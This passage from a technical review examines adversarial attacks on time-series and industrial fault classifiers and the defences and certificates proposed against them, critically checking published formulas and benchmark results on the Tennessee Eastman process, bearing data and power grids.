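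Norm-based training need not harm ordinary accuracy. In the CERN study, fine-tuning improved robustness and left ordinary accuracy almost unchanged. CERN's budget allowed changes of at most 0.12 standard deviations, whereas Belkhouja and Doppa used values of up to 0.4 for FGSM and PGD, which may explain the difference. (Researchers have also compared defences on the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant.)

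### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing can prove robustness without any knowledge of the classifier's structure. It adds Gaussian noise to many copies of a series, classifies each copy, and returns the most common label. For a classifier f, the smoothed classifier is

g(x) = the most probable value of f(x + η), with η drawn from N(0, σ²I)

Let p₁ be the probability of the most common label and p₂ that of the runner-up. The smoothed label then stays the same for every change with a Euclidean size below

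r = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard Gaussian distribution function. If σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, then Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28, Φ⁻¹(0.1) ≈ −1.28, and r ≈ 0.64.

The reason is easiest to see with two classes. The noisy copies form a Gaussian cloud around the series, and 90% of the cloud lies on the correct side of the class boundary. In the worst case, the boundary is a flat plane perpendicular to the attacker's change. To cut off the other 10%, this plane must lie 1.28σ from the cloud's centre, which is 0.64 here. The attacker therefore has to move the cloud at least that far before half the copies fall on the wrong side.

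A radius of 0.64 is small for a long series. In a window of 100 steps and three channels, it allows all 300 readings to change by only 0.037 each. Covering the usual budget of 0.1 per reading would require a radius of 0.1 × √300 ≈ 1.73.

Sampling limits the radius further because it only estimates p₁ and p₂. *Position* (2025), which argues that certified robustness does not yet amount to security, gives the formula with statistical confidence bounds. At 99.9% confidence and σ = 0.5, even 10,000 copies that all receive the same label justify a radius of only 1.60. Reaching 1.73 takes about 26,000 such copies per window, which could be too slow for a plant that classifies thousands of windows an hour.

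Raising σ increases the radius if the votes stay the same, but the extra noise usually makes them less unanimous. *Machine Learning Enhanced Laser Spectroscopy for Multi-Species Gas Detection* (2026), which applies smoothing to a gas sensor's spectra, describes σ as a trade-off between robustness and accuracy. An ordinary classifier may also perform badly because it was not trained on such noisy inputs. Researchers have addressed this by training the classifier on noisy copies, as *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) explains. The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier, not to the original network deployed without the noise and the vote.

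### What the radius means for different channels

The formula adds up squared changes across all channels, so what a given radius guarantees depends on the channels' units. Suppose a reactor's temperature has a standard deviation of 2 °C and its pressure has one of 50 kPa. With the same noise in both channels, a radius of 0.64 allows one temperature reading to change by 0.64 °C, about a third of a standard deviation, but one pressure reading to change by only 0.64 kPa, about a hundredth of a standard deviation. If the plant recorded pressure in bar, the same radius would allow a pressure change of 0.64 bar, or 64 kPa.

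Each channel should therefore have its own noise level σ(c). Dividing each channel by its noise level gives a guarantee for every perturbation that satisfies

Σ over t and c of (δ(t, c) / σ(c))² < ¼ (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))²

With noise of 1 °C for temperature and 25 kPa for pressure, and the same probabilities as before, the right-hand side is about 1.64. One temperature reading may change by up to 1.28 °C, or one pressure reading by up to 32 kPa, if nothing else changes. If both change, they share the 1.64. A temperature change of 1 °C uses 1, which leaves room for a change of up to 20 kPa in one pressure reading.

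The noise should be added to the raw signal, before normalisation. The proof treats everything after the noise as a single function, so it then also covers normalisation and padding. This avoids the special approximations that other proof tools would have needed for CERN's preprocessing. If the noise is added after normalisation, the guarantee covers changes to the normalised values, and it is unclear how large a change to the sensor readings that corresponds to.

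The guarantee also covers impossible changes, such as a rise in temperature with a fall in pressure when the two always rise and fall together. It is still valid, but a proof restricted to feasible changes could cover larger ones.

Gaussian noise does not suit a channel that records whether a valve is open or closed, because a value of 0.3 has no meaning there. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) extends randomized smoothing to inputs that mix continuous and discrete parts. Its examples are images and text, but temperatures and valve states from an industrial plant also mix continuous and discrete values.

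### A certificate for time warping

A Euclidean radius covers few delays, because shifting a sharp pulse by one step is a large Euclidean change. In *Fortifying Time Series*, Liu, Alpcan and colleagues (2026) present what they describe as the first certificate in dynamic time warping (DTW) distance. The certificate applies to anomaly detectors, which score how unusual a window is and raise an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold.

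Percentile smoothing runs the detector on many noisy copies of the input and uses a percentile of the scores, such as the median, instead of their average, so a few extreme scores have little influence. This gives a Euclidean radius r around the input within which the alarm decision cannot change.

To convert r into a DTW distance, they use the fact that DTW may match a reading only with readings at most w steps away. For each reading, they find the highest and lowest values within w steps and take the larger of the two gaps, Δ. Let R be the Euclidean length of all these gaps together and M the largest single gap. According to their theorem, the decision stays the same for every series within a DTW distance of

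e = √(M² + r² − R²) − M if r > R, and 0 otherwise

Suppose a temperature trace of 100 readings rises steadily by 0.05 per step, and w = 1. Every gap is then 0.05, so M = 0.05 and R = 0.5. With r = 0.64, the formula gives e ≈ 0.35.

However, the printed formula seems to give too large a value. Shifting the trace forward by one step and adding 0.02 changes every reading by 0.07, so the Euclidean distance is 0.7, outside the proven radius of 0.64. But DTW can match almost every altered reading with the next original one, which leaves differences of 0.02 and a DTW distance of about 0.22. The formula therefore certifies a series that the smoothing proof does not cover. The triangle inequality gives a safe value of r − R, which is 0.14 here.

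The method also needs a slowly changing signal or a narrow limit on warping. If DTW may match readings up to ten steps apart, each gap in the example grows to 0.5 and R grows to 5, so a Euclidean radius of 0.64 gives no DTW guarantee. The single pulse (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) changes so abruptly that R is 1.73 even with w = 1.

Liu and colleagues also tested the smoothed detectors with a DTW-based attack and report F1 scores up to 18.7% better than those of detectors with ordinary Euclidean certificates. This result measures resistance to one attack, so it stands even if the formula needs correcting.

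### A budget on statistical features

Belkhouja and Doppa replace the distance between two series with limits on their statistics. An altered series is admissible if, for every chosen feature Sᵢ and every channel,

|Sᵢ(x′) − Sᵢ(x)| ≤ εᵢ

An altered series should pass stated checks, in this case on its mean, standard deviation, root mean square, and either skewness or kurtosis. A check of the mean rules out a constant offset, but a delayed pulse passes because it has the same values in a different order.

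That indifference to order is also the main weakness. Reversing a rising temperature trace produces a falling one with exactly the same mean, standard deviation, skewness, kurtosis and root mean square. Synthetic Control, one of the datasets in their tests, has separate classes for rising and falling trends, so the budget contains real members of another class even if every εᵢ is zero.

The attack does not search for a perturbation directly. It transforms each series with a polynomial,

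x′ = a₀ + a₁x + a₂x²

with separate coefficients for every channel and time step. Gradient descent chooses the coefficients to minimise the sum of two losses, one for missing the target class and one for changes in the features. The second loss discourages such changes, but it does not strictly enforce the limits.

The paper argues that polynomials reach more adversarial samples than added perturbations do. This is true for a universal attack, where the same coefficients are applied to many series, because a fixed perturbation adds the same values to every series, while the term a₁x depends on the series. It can't be true for a single series, because an added perturbation that may take any value at every reading can produce any series.

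The attack was tested on nine datasets. On the two multivariate movement datasets, WISDM and HAPT, it reached the target class in at least 70% of attempts in most settings. Samples computed on a convolutional network also fooled an LSTM that the attack had not used. Success ranged from 89% on simulated shapes to 5.7% on pen strokes. Adversarial training with these samples preserved accuracy on unaltered data and sometimes improved it, for example from 90% to 97% for one network on Synthetic Control.

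The certificate starts with the mean. It adds two kinds of Gaussian noise to the series, one with zero mean and one whose mean in each channel is μ, and compares the labels that result. Both kinds have the same covariance matrix. If the most common labels differ, the algorithm declines to certify. Otherwise, the theorem limits the largest shift in any channel's mean:

‖μ‖∞² ≤ max over α of (2 / (α·S)) · B(α)

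B(α) = −ln(1 − p₁ − p₂ + 2·[½(p₁^(1−α) + p₂^(1−α))]^(1/(1−α)))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two largest class probabilities, S is the sum of all entries of the covariance matrix, and α is a positive number other than 1. The proof compares the two noise distributions by their Rényi divergence, a measure of how different they are. If the most common label changes, this divergence must be at least B(α), so the label cannot change when the divergence is smaller.

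As printed, the proof multiplies by the covariance matrix where the standard formula for this divergence uses its inverse. For one reading with a noise variance of 0.1 and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the printed theorem allows a shift of about 3.3. With the inverse, the limit is about 0.33, which fits the radius of 0.41 from randomised smoothing with the same noise. The printed bound also grows as the noise shrinks, so the guarantee would be almost unlimited with hardly any noise.

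Even with this correction, the theorem would cover less than the paper claims. The proof concerns a constant shift in a channel's mean, averaged over Gaussian noise, but the paper applies the result to every series whose mean stays within the bound δ. Reversing a trend does not change its mean, so no classifier that distinguishes rising from falling traces could satisfy that claim for any δ.

Because of these problems, the published certificates are not a reliable guarantee against attacks that preserve statistics. On WISDM, the algorithm certified a shift of at least 1 in the mean for about 28% of test series, and on HAPT, adversarial training increased the certified share by up to 20 percentage points. The comparison before and after adversarial training may still show that the network became steadier under noise.

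### Jacobian regularisation

Another defence penalises sensitivity during training, so it does not need to choose an attack. The Jacobian J is the table of derivatives of every output with respect to every reading. A small perturbation δ changes the outputs by about Jδ, and this change is at most the size of J times the size of δ. Training therefore minimises

L(θ, x, y) + λ · ‖J(x)‖²

where ‖J(x)‖² is the sum of all squared derivatives and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense Method Based on Multivariable Time Series Data*, used this to protect an autoencoder that detects attacks on an industrial water system. They first designed samples that evade the detector, then added the Jacobian to its training objective, and report that this improved its defence on the BATADAL water dataset.

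The penalty controls the slope only at the training series, so it does not guarantee that the class boundary is far from them. Suppose the score for a single reading x is tanh(10x), with the boundary at x = 0. At x = 0.5, the score is almost 1 and the slope is only 0.0018. If the slope stayed constant, the reading would have to change by about 550 to reach the boundary, but a change of 0.5 is enough. A network can similarly reduce the penalty by becoming flat around the training series and steep between them.

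### Cleaning inputs and hidden gradients

A defender can also try to remove the perturbation by reconstructing each series with an autoencoder trained on ordinary recordings, then classifying the reconstruction. Like a VAE's smoothing, this should remove most of a sawtooth perturbation, but it can also remove the signs of a real fault. It may preserve a constant offset if ordinary recordings also differ in level.

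Test results depend heavily on what the attacker knows. The defence may look excellent if the researcher computes perturbations for the classifier alone and then cleans the series with the autoencoder. But an attacker who knows about the autoencoder can treat it and the classifier as one network, f(Dec(Enc(x))), and run PGD through both to search for perturbations that remain effective after reconstruction. An attack redesigned for a particular defence is called an adaptive attack.

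Some cleaning steps remove the gradient that PGD follows. Suppose a defence rounds every reading to the nearest multiple of 0.5. Readings of 0.24 and 0.241 both become 0, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction in which to move. In a test, PGD would never change the label. But adding 0.02 to the reading of 0.24 gives 0.26, which rounds to 0.5. The defence has made the change 25 times as large, and the classifier may now be easier to fool than it was without the defence.

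An adaptive attack can get round this by rounding as usual to compute the output, but treating the rounding step as if it left readings unchanged when computing the gradient. If the defence uses randomness to clean the series, the attacker can average the gradient over many draws. Query attacks and surrogates avoid the problem because they don't need the defended model's gradients. Belkhouja and Doppa cite 2018 work by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, who used new attacks to show that hiding gradients does not make a network robust.

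Hidden gradients can often be detected from attack results. Results are suspicious if one gradient step does more damage than ten, or if an attack without gradients beats PGD, as SimBA did on the forecasting model TimeMoE. Accuracy should also eventually fall close to zero as the budget increases. If it doesn't, the attack has probably failed, and the measured accuracy is not evidence of robustness.

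*Fortifying Time Series* states that adaptive attackers often circumvent input cleaning, distillation and adversarial training. Its own method also uses a denoiser to clean the noisy copies of the input, but the smoothing proof covers the denoiser and the detector together as one function. The guarantee therefore holds for any attack within the Euclidean radius, including one designed with full knowledge of both.

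### Explanations as a check

An engineer might catch wrong labels by checking which readings an explainer marks, since a strange explanation could reveal an attack. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks*, from February 2026, tests whether an attacker can change the label and still produce the explanation the engineer expects.

The attacker has full access to both models and chooses a wrong label and a reference explanation. The reference is the region that determines the class if the dataset identifies it, and otherwise the top 10% of readings in the explanation before the attack. The attack, TSEF, alternates between two stages. It first looks for short, connected stretches of the series whose removal would help both aims. It then strengthens or weakens individual frequencies within those stretches, because scattered changes to single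 readings tend to produce scattered explanations.

Each reading may change by up to a tenth of the series' range. For a normalised series that runs from −2 to 3, this limit is 0.5, five times the limit in most of the early studies.

The researchers attacked a transformer on six datasets with three explainers. The table gives results for one explainer, TimeX++. "Label" is the share of series that received the attacker's chosen label. "Explanation" is the area under the precision–recall curve, which measures agreement with the reference (1 is perfect).

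| Dataset | Random changes: label | Random changes: explanation | PGD: label | PGD: explanation | TSEF: label | TSEF: explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LowVar (simulated) | 0.014 | 0.786 | 0.846 | 0.258 | 0.848 | 0.845 |
| SeqComb-UV (simulated) | 0.027 | 0.471 | 0.502 | 0.465 | 0.568 | 0.577 |
| SeqComb-MV (simulated) | 0.090 | 0.452 | 0.745 | 0.484 | 0.789 | 0.661 |
| ECG (heartbeats) | 0.093 | 0.636 | 0.946 | 0.639 | 0.951 | 0.713 |
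| PAM (movement) | – | – | 0.597 | 0.696 | 0.614 | 0.876 |
| Epilepsy (brain signals) | – | – | 0.191 | 0.658 | 0.199 | 0.912 |

TSEF changed labels at least as often as PGD on every dataset here and kept the explanation closer to the reference. The difference is largest on LowVar, where only PGD scattered the explanation. On Epilepsy, both attacks got only about a fifth of the seizures classified as "no seizure". TSEF also produced the chosen label for over 99% of LowVar series on a convolutional network and on TimesFM, a pretrained model, so the weakness is not specific to transformers.

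On SeqComb-UV, SeqComb-MV and ECG, explanations after a PGD attack agreed with the true region about as well as explanations after random changes that rarely produced the chosen label. An engineer who judged the explanation by whether it marked the right region would therefore have had little warning even of an ordinary attack like PGD, which is not designed to control the explanation. Comparing it with the explanation of the unaltered series might have revealed more, but the unaltered series is usually not available in a plant under attack.

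An unchanged explanation is unsurprising in some of these cases, because it shows where the classifier found its evidence but not whether it interpreted that evidence correctly. In the ECG data, two of the three classes are blocks in the left and right branches of the heart's conduction system. Doctors recognise both from the same part of the heartbeat, so an explanation can mark the correct part even when the classifier confuses the two. Likewise, an explainer may highlight the moment when a reactor's pressure jumps, whether the label is "blocked valve" or "failed sensor".

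A scattered explanation can still be a reason to inspect a window, as PGD's results on LowVar show, but a plausible explanation is not evidence that the label is right. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) proves that image explanations are stable, pixel by pixel. A similar proof for time series would stop an attacker from altering the explanation, but it would not protect against TSEF, which is designed to change the label while leaving the explanation as it was. The guarantee therefore has to cover the label. An independent measurement, such as a second pressure sensor that the attacker does not control, would be a better check than an explanation computed from the same altered signal.

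## Attacks on industrial fault classifiers

A fault classifier uses a plant's sensor data to detect and identify faults. It can miss a fault, raise a false alarm, name the wrong fault, or name the right one too late. *Black-box adversarial examples via frequency distortion against fault diagnosis systems* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes the consequences of missed faults and false alarms for rotating machines. If an attack makes a faulty machine look healthy, the machine may break down and endanger employees, whereas a false alarm stops production for needless maintenance. A wrong diagnosis wastes time on the wrong part, but staff still know to look for a fault. A late diagnosis may do little harm if the fault develops over days, or as much as a missed fault if the damage takes minutes.

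Accuracy counts all these errors equally. Suppose a needless shutdown costs a plant €20,000 and a missed fault costs €1 million. A classifier that causes ten needless shutdowns then costs €200,000, while one that makes a single error and misses a fault costs five times as much. (An anomaly detector, which learns only from normal operation, cannot name the wrong fault because it names none.)

### The Tennessee Eastman process

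Most research on attacks against plant classifiers uses the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that Downs and Vogel published in 1993. *Combining SHAP and Causal Analysis for Interpretable Fault Detection in Industrial Processes* (2025) describes the plant's five main units: a reactor, a condenser, a compressor, a separator and a stripper. Gases react to form two products, G and H, and the plant recycles part of what is left over, so a disturbance in one unit spreads to the others.

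The usual datasets record 52 variables every three minutes. Of these, 41 are measurements, such as temperatures and pressures, and 11 are manipulated variables, such as valve positions, which the control system sets. *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools* (2026), which uses the simulation to test language models, lists some of the faults. Fault 4 affects the temperature of the reactor's cooling water, fault 6 is a loss of feed A, fault 13 is a slow drift in the reaction, and fault 15 is a sticking valve in the condenser's cooling system.

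An attacker can alter what a classifier receives only by controlling the sensors or the path from the sensors to the classifier. Pozdnyakov, Kovalenko and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Fault Detection and Diagnosis*, consider attacks feasible for someone with access to the plant's data exchange system. In their tests, the attacker can change all 52 variables, including the control system's commands, at every time step.

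The tests also alter recorded data, so the simulated plant never reacts to the attack. This is realistic if the false values reach only the classifier. If they also reached the control system, it would open or close valves, which would change the process and produce readings that the recordings don't contain.

### Three networks and six attacks

Pozdnyakov and colleagues used an extended version of the dataset, with 100 runs for each of 28 faults and 2,000 time steps per run. They trained three networks on windows of 32 steps, about an hour and a half of data:

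- a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which treats all 32 × 52 = 1,664 values as one long list;
- a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a recurrent network similar to an LSTM;
- a temporal convolutional network (TCN), whose filters use only current and earlier readings.

Without an attack, they classified 88.7%, 90.7% and 89.9% of the windows correctly.

The mildest of the six attacks changes each reading by +ε or −ε at random. Four others, FGSM, PGD, Carlini–Wagner (C&W) and DeepFool, use the network's gradients. DeepFool repeatedly moves the window towards the nearest class boundary. The sixth attack trains a surrogate MLP on the network's outputs and applies FGSM to it. All the attacks have the same limit on the maximum norm of the perturbation. The data are standardised over the whole dataset.

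The table shows accuracy at two budgets, without a defence.

| Attack | MLP, 0.03 | MLP, 0.30 | GRU, 0.03 | GRU, 0.30 | TCN, 0.03 | TCN, 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.83 | 0.42 |
| FGSM | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| FGSM on a surrogate | 0.54 | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| PGD | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
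| DeepFool | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| C&W | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.19 |

(For the MLP, the DeepFool and C&W results are identical at every budget, so one row may be a copying error.)

With a budget of 0.03, every attack except random noise cuts accuracy to 0.54 or below. The surrogate attack does about as much damage as the attacks with full access, and Pozdnyakov and colleagues consider it potentially the most dangerous because it needs only the classifier's inputs and outputs. On the MLP at ε = 0.30, it lowers accuracy more than PGD does. PGD's result barely changes between the two budgets, so the attack probably got stuck, and 0.46 is a poor measure of the MLP's robustness.

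The damage from random noise is more surprising, because random changes should mostly cancel. At ε = 0.06, noise lowers the TCN's accuracy to 0.55, not far above FGSM's 0.44. The standardisation may explain part of this. Some faults push a variable far from its normal value, which inflates its standard deviation over the whole dataset. If the inflated standard deviation is ten times the one in normal operation, ε = 0.06 amounts to 0.6 normal standard deviations, which could easily hide a subtle fault. A network this sensitive to noise would have trouble in a real plant even if nobody attacked it.

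### What the defences cost

Pozdnyakov and colleagues tested five defences and a combination of two of them:

- Adversarial training used equal amounts of original data and PGD samples, with budgets up to 0.3.
- An autoencoder reconstructed each window, and the classifier trained on the reconstructions.
- Quantisation rounded every reading to one of 32 values.
- Regularisation penalised sensitivity to changes in the direction of the loss gradient.
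- Defensive distillation trained a second network on the first one's softened probabilities.
- The combination used FGSM samples at ε = 0.1 for adversarial training and quantised the data, apparently to 256 values.

The next table gives the TCN's accuracy without an attack and its lowest accuracy under any of the six attacks at each budget. The attack figures are upper limits on worst-case accuracy, because an attacker could choose whichever attack works best on each window.

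| Defence | No attack | ε = 0.06 | ε = 0.15 | ε = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| Adversarial training | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Autoencoder | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Quantisation | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| Regularisation | about 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| Distillation | about 0.91 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| Combination | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.42 |

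(The approximate figures are accuracies under the weakest noise, since the benchmark does not list results without an attack for those two defences.)

With distillation, the TCN keeps an accuracy of 0.87 under FGSM and 0.81 under PGD even at ε = 0.30, but random noise of the same size lowers it to 0.42, which is a sign of hidden gradients. A test with only FGSM and PGD would therefore overstate the robustness that distillation provides. Quantisation shows the same pattern, with an accuracy of 0.81 under DeepFool and 0.45 under noise. Adversarial training is the most credible of these defences because its accuracy is similar under noise (0.76) and the other attacks (0.72 to 0.74).

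It lowers ordinary accuracy by 13 percentage points, whereas *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* found no loss after fine-tuning with smaller perturbations. The benchmark does not show which windows the network misclassifies as a result. If the 28 faults are equally common, the classifier could be slightly worse at recognising all of them, or it could miss nearly four of them entirely. Plant operators could perhaps accept the first outcome but not the second.

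Adversarial training also improves average accuracy only if attacks are frequent. At ε = 0.15, it raises accuracy by 44 points during an attack and lowers it by 13 points the rest of the time, so it breaks even if the plant is under attack about 23% of the time. No plant operator expects attacks that often, so the defence is justified only if errors during an attack do far more harm than ordinary ones, for example because the attacker strikes when a dangerous fault occurs.

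The combination seems to avoid this trade-off, losing only one point. Pozdnyakov and colleagues conclude that it protects well against most attacks except PGD with a large budget. However, PGD reduces the MLP with this defence to 0.54 at ε = 0.06, which is not a large budget.

Training the TCN on FGSM samples with ε fixed at 0.1 preserved its full accuracy of 0.90 on ordinary data but did not protect it at ε = 0.05 or 0.2. Every perturbation allowed at 0.05 is also allowed at 0.1, so a network that is robust at 0.1 must also be robust at 0.05. The TCN had apparently learned to recognise FGSM perturbations of one size. The combination relies on the same training samples, which is a more basic reason for doubt. Under the surrogate attack, its accuracy on the TCN falls to 0.70 at ε = 0.03 and then rises to 0.74 at 0.12, although a larger budget should not weaken an attack that uses it well.

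The benchmark results are more encouraging for ordinary noise. Under random noise at ε = 0.12, the regularised TCN still had an accuracy of 0.79, compared with 0.49 for the unprotected TCN. Such a defence may therefore still be useful for worn or noisy sensors, even if it fails against an attacker.

### Changing a single variable

An attacker is more likely to control one variable than all 52 in the Tennessee Eastman data. In *One-Variable Attack on The Industrial Fault Classification System and Its Defense*, Zhuo, Shardt and Ge (2022) tested a one-variable attack on this data, which covers 21 faults and normal operation, and on a dataset of steel plate defects. Their classifiers read single time steps instead of windows. The attack needs only the classifier's outputs, so it also works on models without gradients.

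The attack tries one variable after another until a change within the budget alters the label. Engineers often view the data on a plot that reduces many variables to two or three axes, so the attack starts with the variables that move a point least on that plot. Suppose the horizontal position is 0.8 times the temperature plus 0.1 times the flow, and the vertical position is 0.3 times the temperature plus 0.05 times the flow. The coefficients add up to 1.1 for temperature and 0.15 for flow, so the attack tries the flow first. On Tennessee Eastman data, this order reduced the average movement on a principal-component plot from 0.110 to 0.007. A chart of the altered sensor alone might still show the change.

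Zhuo and colleagues scaled each variable from 0 to 1 and set the attack budget as a percentage of the variable's value, so at 10% a reading of 0.8 could change by up to 0.08. The neural network classified 75.8% of the test samples correctly without an attack. The attack changed the label of 36.5% of these samples with a 10% budget and 62.6% with a 20% budget, lowering overall accuracy to about 48% and 28% respectively. A nearest-neighbour classifier and a support vector machine were somewhat more resistant, but their accuracy was below 58% even without an attack.

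At the same Euclidean distance, changing one variable worked nearly as well as PGD on the Tennessee Eastman data and better on the steel plates. Attacks that use the sign of the gradient are designed for the maximum norm, so a Euclidean comparison puts them at a disadvantage. For example, if a linear score has 50 variables, one with a weight of 1 and 49 with a weight of 0.1, a change of Euclidean length 1 in the first variable shifts the score by 1. FGSM spreads the same length evenly over all 50 variables, so each moves by 1/√50 ≈ 0.14 and the score shifts by only 0.83.

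The success rate also overstates what an attacker could achieve by controlling one sensor. The attack may pick a different variable for each sample, so an attacker would need access to many sensors to repeat the result throughout a fault. An attacker with access to only one sensor could succeed only on the samples for which changing that sensor's reading is enough to fool the classifier.

The attack's success rate depends strongly on the fault. Fault 7 was the hardest to disguise, while faults 15, 16 and 21, which were already difficult for the network to classify, were the easiest. For fault 4, changing any one of about 31 variables, on average, could make the network report fault 11. In the simulation, both faults concern the temperature of the reactor's cooling water, which jumps in fault 4 and fluctuates in fault 11. An engineer who received the wrong label would therefore still inspect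 the right part of the plant, so the error would probably do little harm even though the attack counts as a success.

As a defence, Zhuo and colleagues trained the network on samples in which they changed only the half of the variables with the largest gradients for the fault in question. This reduced the attack's success rate, though less than FGSM training did at larger budgets. Accuracy without an attack was 2.27% higher than with FGSM training and 0.63% higher than with ordinary training. The 0.63% gain is about 20 of roughly 3,300 test samples, so it may be due to chance. The results are at least evidence that training against a narrower attack need not reduce accuracy much.

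### Rotating machines

More recent studies have moved from simulated plants to real machines. Lee and colleagues attacked classifiers that diagnose bearings from vibration. In the system they describe, sensors send signals through local devices to a well-protected server, so an attacker may be able to alter the signals but cannot read the classifier's parameters. They therefore consider white-box tests unrealistic and compute every perturbation on a surrogate model with a different architecture.

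The FITA method uses the fact that engineers recognise bearing faults by their frequencies. It averages the spectra of the recordings in each class, then runs an attack similar to PGD with an extra term that moves the signal's spectrum away from its own class's average and towards another class's. In one of the datasets, healthy bearings vibrate most strongly at about 4.2 and 8.4 kHz. When FITA disguised a damaged bearing as healthy, these two peaks grew, whereas PGD and FGSM changed the label without producing them. An engineer who checked the spectrum could therefore have noticed the older attacks more easily.

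The researchers used six networks and two datasets, the public CWRU recordings and their own DU recordings. Each window held 2,048 readings, and ε was 0.1 on signals scaled from −1 to 1. The table shows the mean F1 score of five networks when the sixth, a convolutional network, served as the surrogate, with lower scores indicating more effective attacks.

| Aim of the attack | Dataset | PGD | FITA |
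|---|---|---|---|
| Any wrong class | CWRU | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Any wrong class | DU | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| A chosen class | CWRU | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| A chosen class | DU | 0.87 | 0.64 |

PGD almost never produced a chosen class on the CWRU data, so testing with PGD alone would have made these classifiers look safe against an attacker who wants to hide a fault. Knowledge of the machine helped the attacker more than a stronger optimiser would have, except when the surrogate resembled its target. With an LSTM-based surrogate and a GRU-based target, PGD reduced the F1 score on the DU data to zero, while FITA left it at 0.34.

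The CWRU results may not carry over to other machines. *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models* (2025) found that a convolutional network reached 99.96% on this dataset when the training and test sets contained the same physical bearings under different operating conditions. Such a network may recognise the individual bearing rather than the fault. If the surrogate and the target have both learned the same few bearings, attacks should transfer between them more easily than in a factory, where the attacker may have recordings only from other machines.

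Bezyrgiannidis, Polymeropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Vulnerabilities*, changed the machine and its sensor instead of the data. Working with a Greek fibre factory during planned stops, they disturbed a fan in five ways that imitate maintenance mistakes. They tested four networks that sort windows into four classes: normal, bearing fault, unbalanced impeller and cracked support. The table shows how the most accurate one, a residual network, labelled most of the windows.

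| Disturbance | Most common label | Share of windows |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned sensor | Normal | 50.4% |
| Loose motor foot | Cracked support | 66.9% |
| Badly fitting shaft | Normal | 68.7% |
| Loose bearing cap | Bearing fault | 61.2% |
| Weight on the impeller | Unbalanced impeller | 89.3% |

The paper averages the last column, which gives 67.3%, and treats a higher value as a sign of weakness. But a weight on one side of an impeller unbalances it, so the last label seems correct. A loose bearing cap is also a problem at the bearing. These are not adversarial samples in the sense used so far, because the disturbance changed the machine's true condition, and none of the four classes describes that condition exactly. A classifier that spread its answers evenly over all four classes would score better on this measure but be less useful.

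The misaligned sensor caused the clearest error, because the fan was unchanged. The network labelled 35.8% of the windows recorded with that sensor "cracked support", which could lead to a needless repair. This can happen without an attack if a technician puts a sensor back at a slightly wrong angle.

According to Bezyrgiannidis and colleagues, a 2025 study of the Tennessee Eastman process by Shaik and others showed that attacks can make LSTM and GRU models misclassify one fault as another.

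### Power systems

Attacks on power grids have to satisfy physical laws that the plant benchmarks ignore. Grid operators compare measurements from different places, and a bad-data detector rejects inconsistent combinations. *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (2026) concludes that attacks taken directly from image recognition are therefore ineffective, although researchers have adapted the C&W attack to get past the detector. The attacker usually also wants the false data to affect the grid, for example by misleading its operators, but a perturbation that fools the classifier may weaken that effect.

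The flows into and out of a unit must balance over time, but the Tennessee Eastman tests do not compare sensors to check this. A simple comparison might reject many of the perturbations in the benchmark, so the accuracies measured under attack could underestimate those in a plant that makes such comparisons.

Researchers also disagree about what to assume the attacker knows. *QSTAformer* (2025), which proposes a transformer for predicting whether a grid's voltage will remain stable after a disturbance, leaves out black-box attacks on the grounds that they pose a limited threat to power systems. Lee and colleagues take the opposite view for factories. Full access is the safer assumption when testing a defence, because an attacker who has the model's parameters can also do anything an outsider can, but black-box results are more relevant for estimating how likely an attack is to succeed in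 practice. *AI-Enhanced Resilience in Power Systems* (2025) simulates attacks on voltage-stability prediction with FGSM and recommends the method for its speed, although a single gradient step is a weak test of robustness.

### From windows to missed faults

Nearly all these studies report errors per window or per sample, but operators care whether the classifier detects the fault at all. Suppose a fault lasts 20 windows, and an attack changes each window's label to "normal" with 80% probability. The plant raises an alarm as soon as one window gets a fault label, so the attack has to succeed on all 20 to hide the fault.

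Suppose an attack succeeds on 80% of fault windows, each fault spans 20 windows, and the plant misses a fault only when the attack succeeds on all 20. If the attack succeeds independently on each window, the plant misses 0.8²⁰ ≈ 1.2% of faults. If it instead succeeds on either all of a fault's windows or none, the plant misses 80%. Accuracy on the fault windows is 20% in both cases.

Real attacks should fall somewhere in between. If p is the probability that the attack also works on the next window after it has worked on one, the share of missed faults is 0.8 · p¹⁹:

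| p | Missed faults |
|---|---|
| 80% (independent windows) | 1.2% |
| 95% | 30% |
| 99% | 66% |
| 100% | 80% |

Neighbouring windows are far from independent because they share readings. When a window of 32 readings moves forward one step at a time, the first and twentieth windows still have 13 readings in common. In the CERN study, one perturbation misled the classifier over a run of neighbouring windows, which also suggests that errors can persist. But researchers who attack every window separately may get a high success rate that a perturbation consistent across windows could not match.

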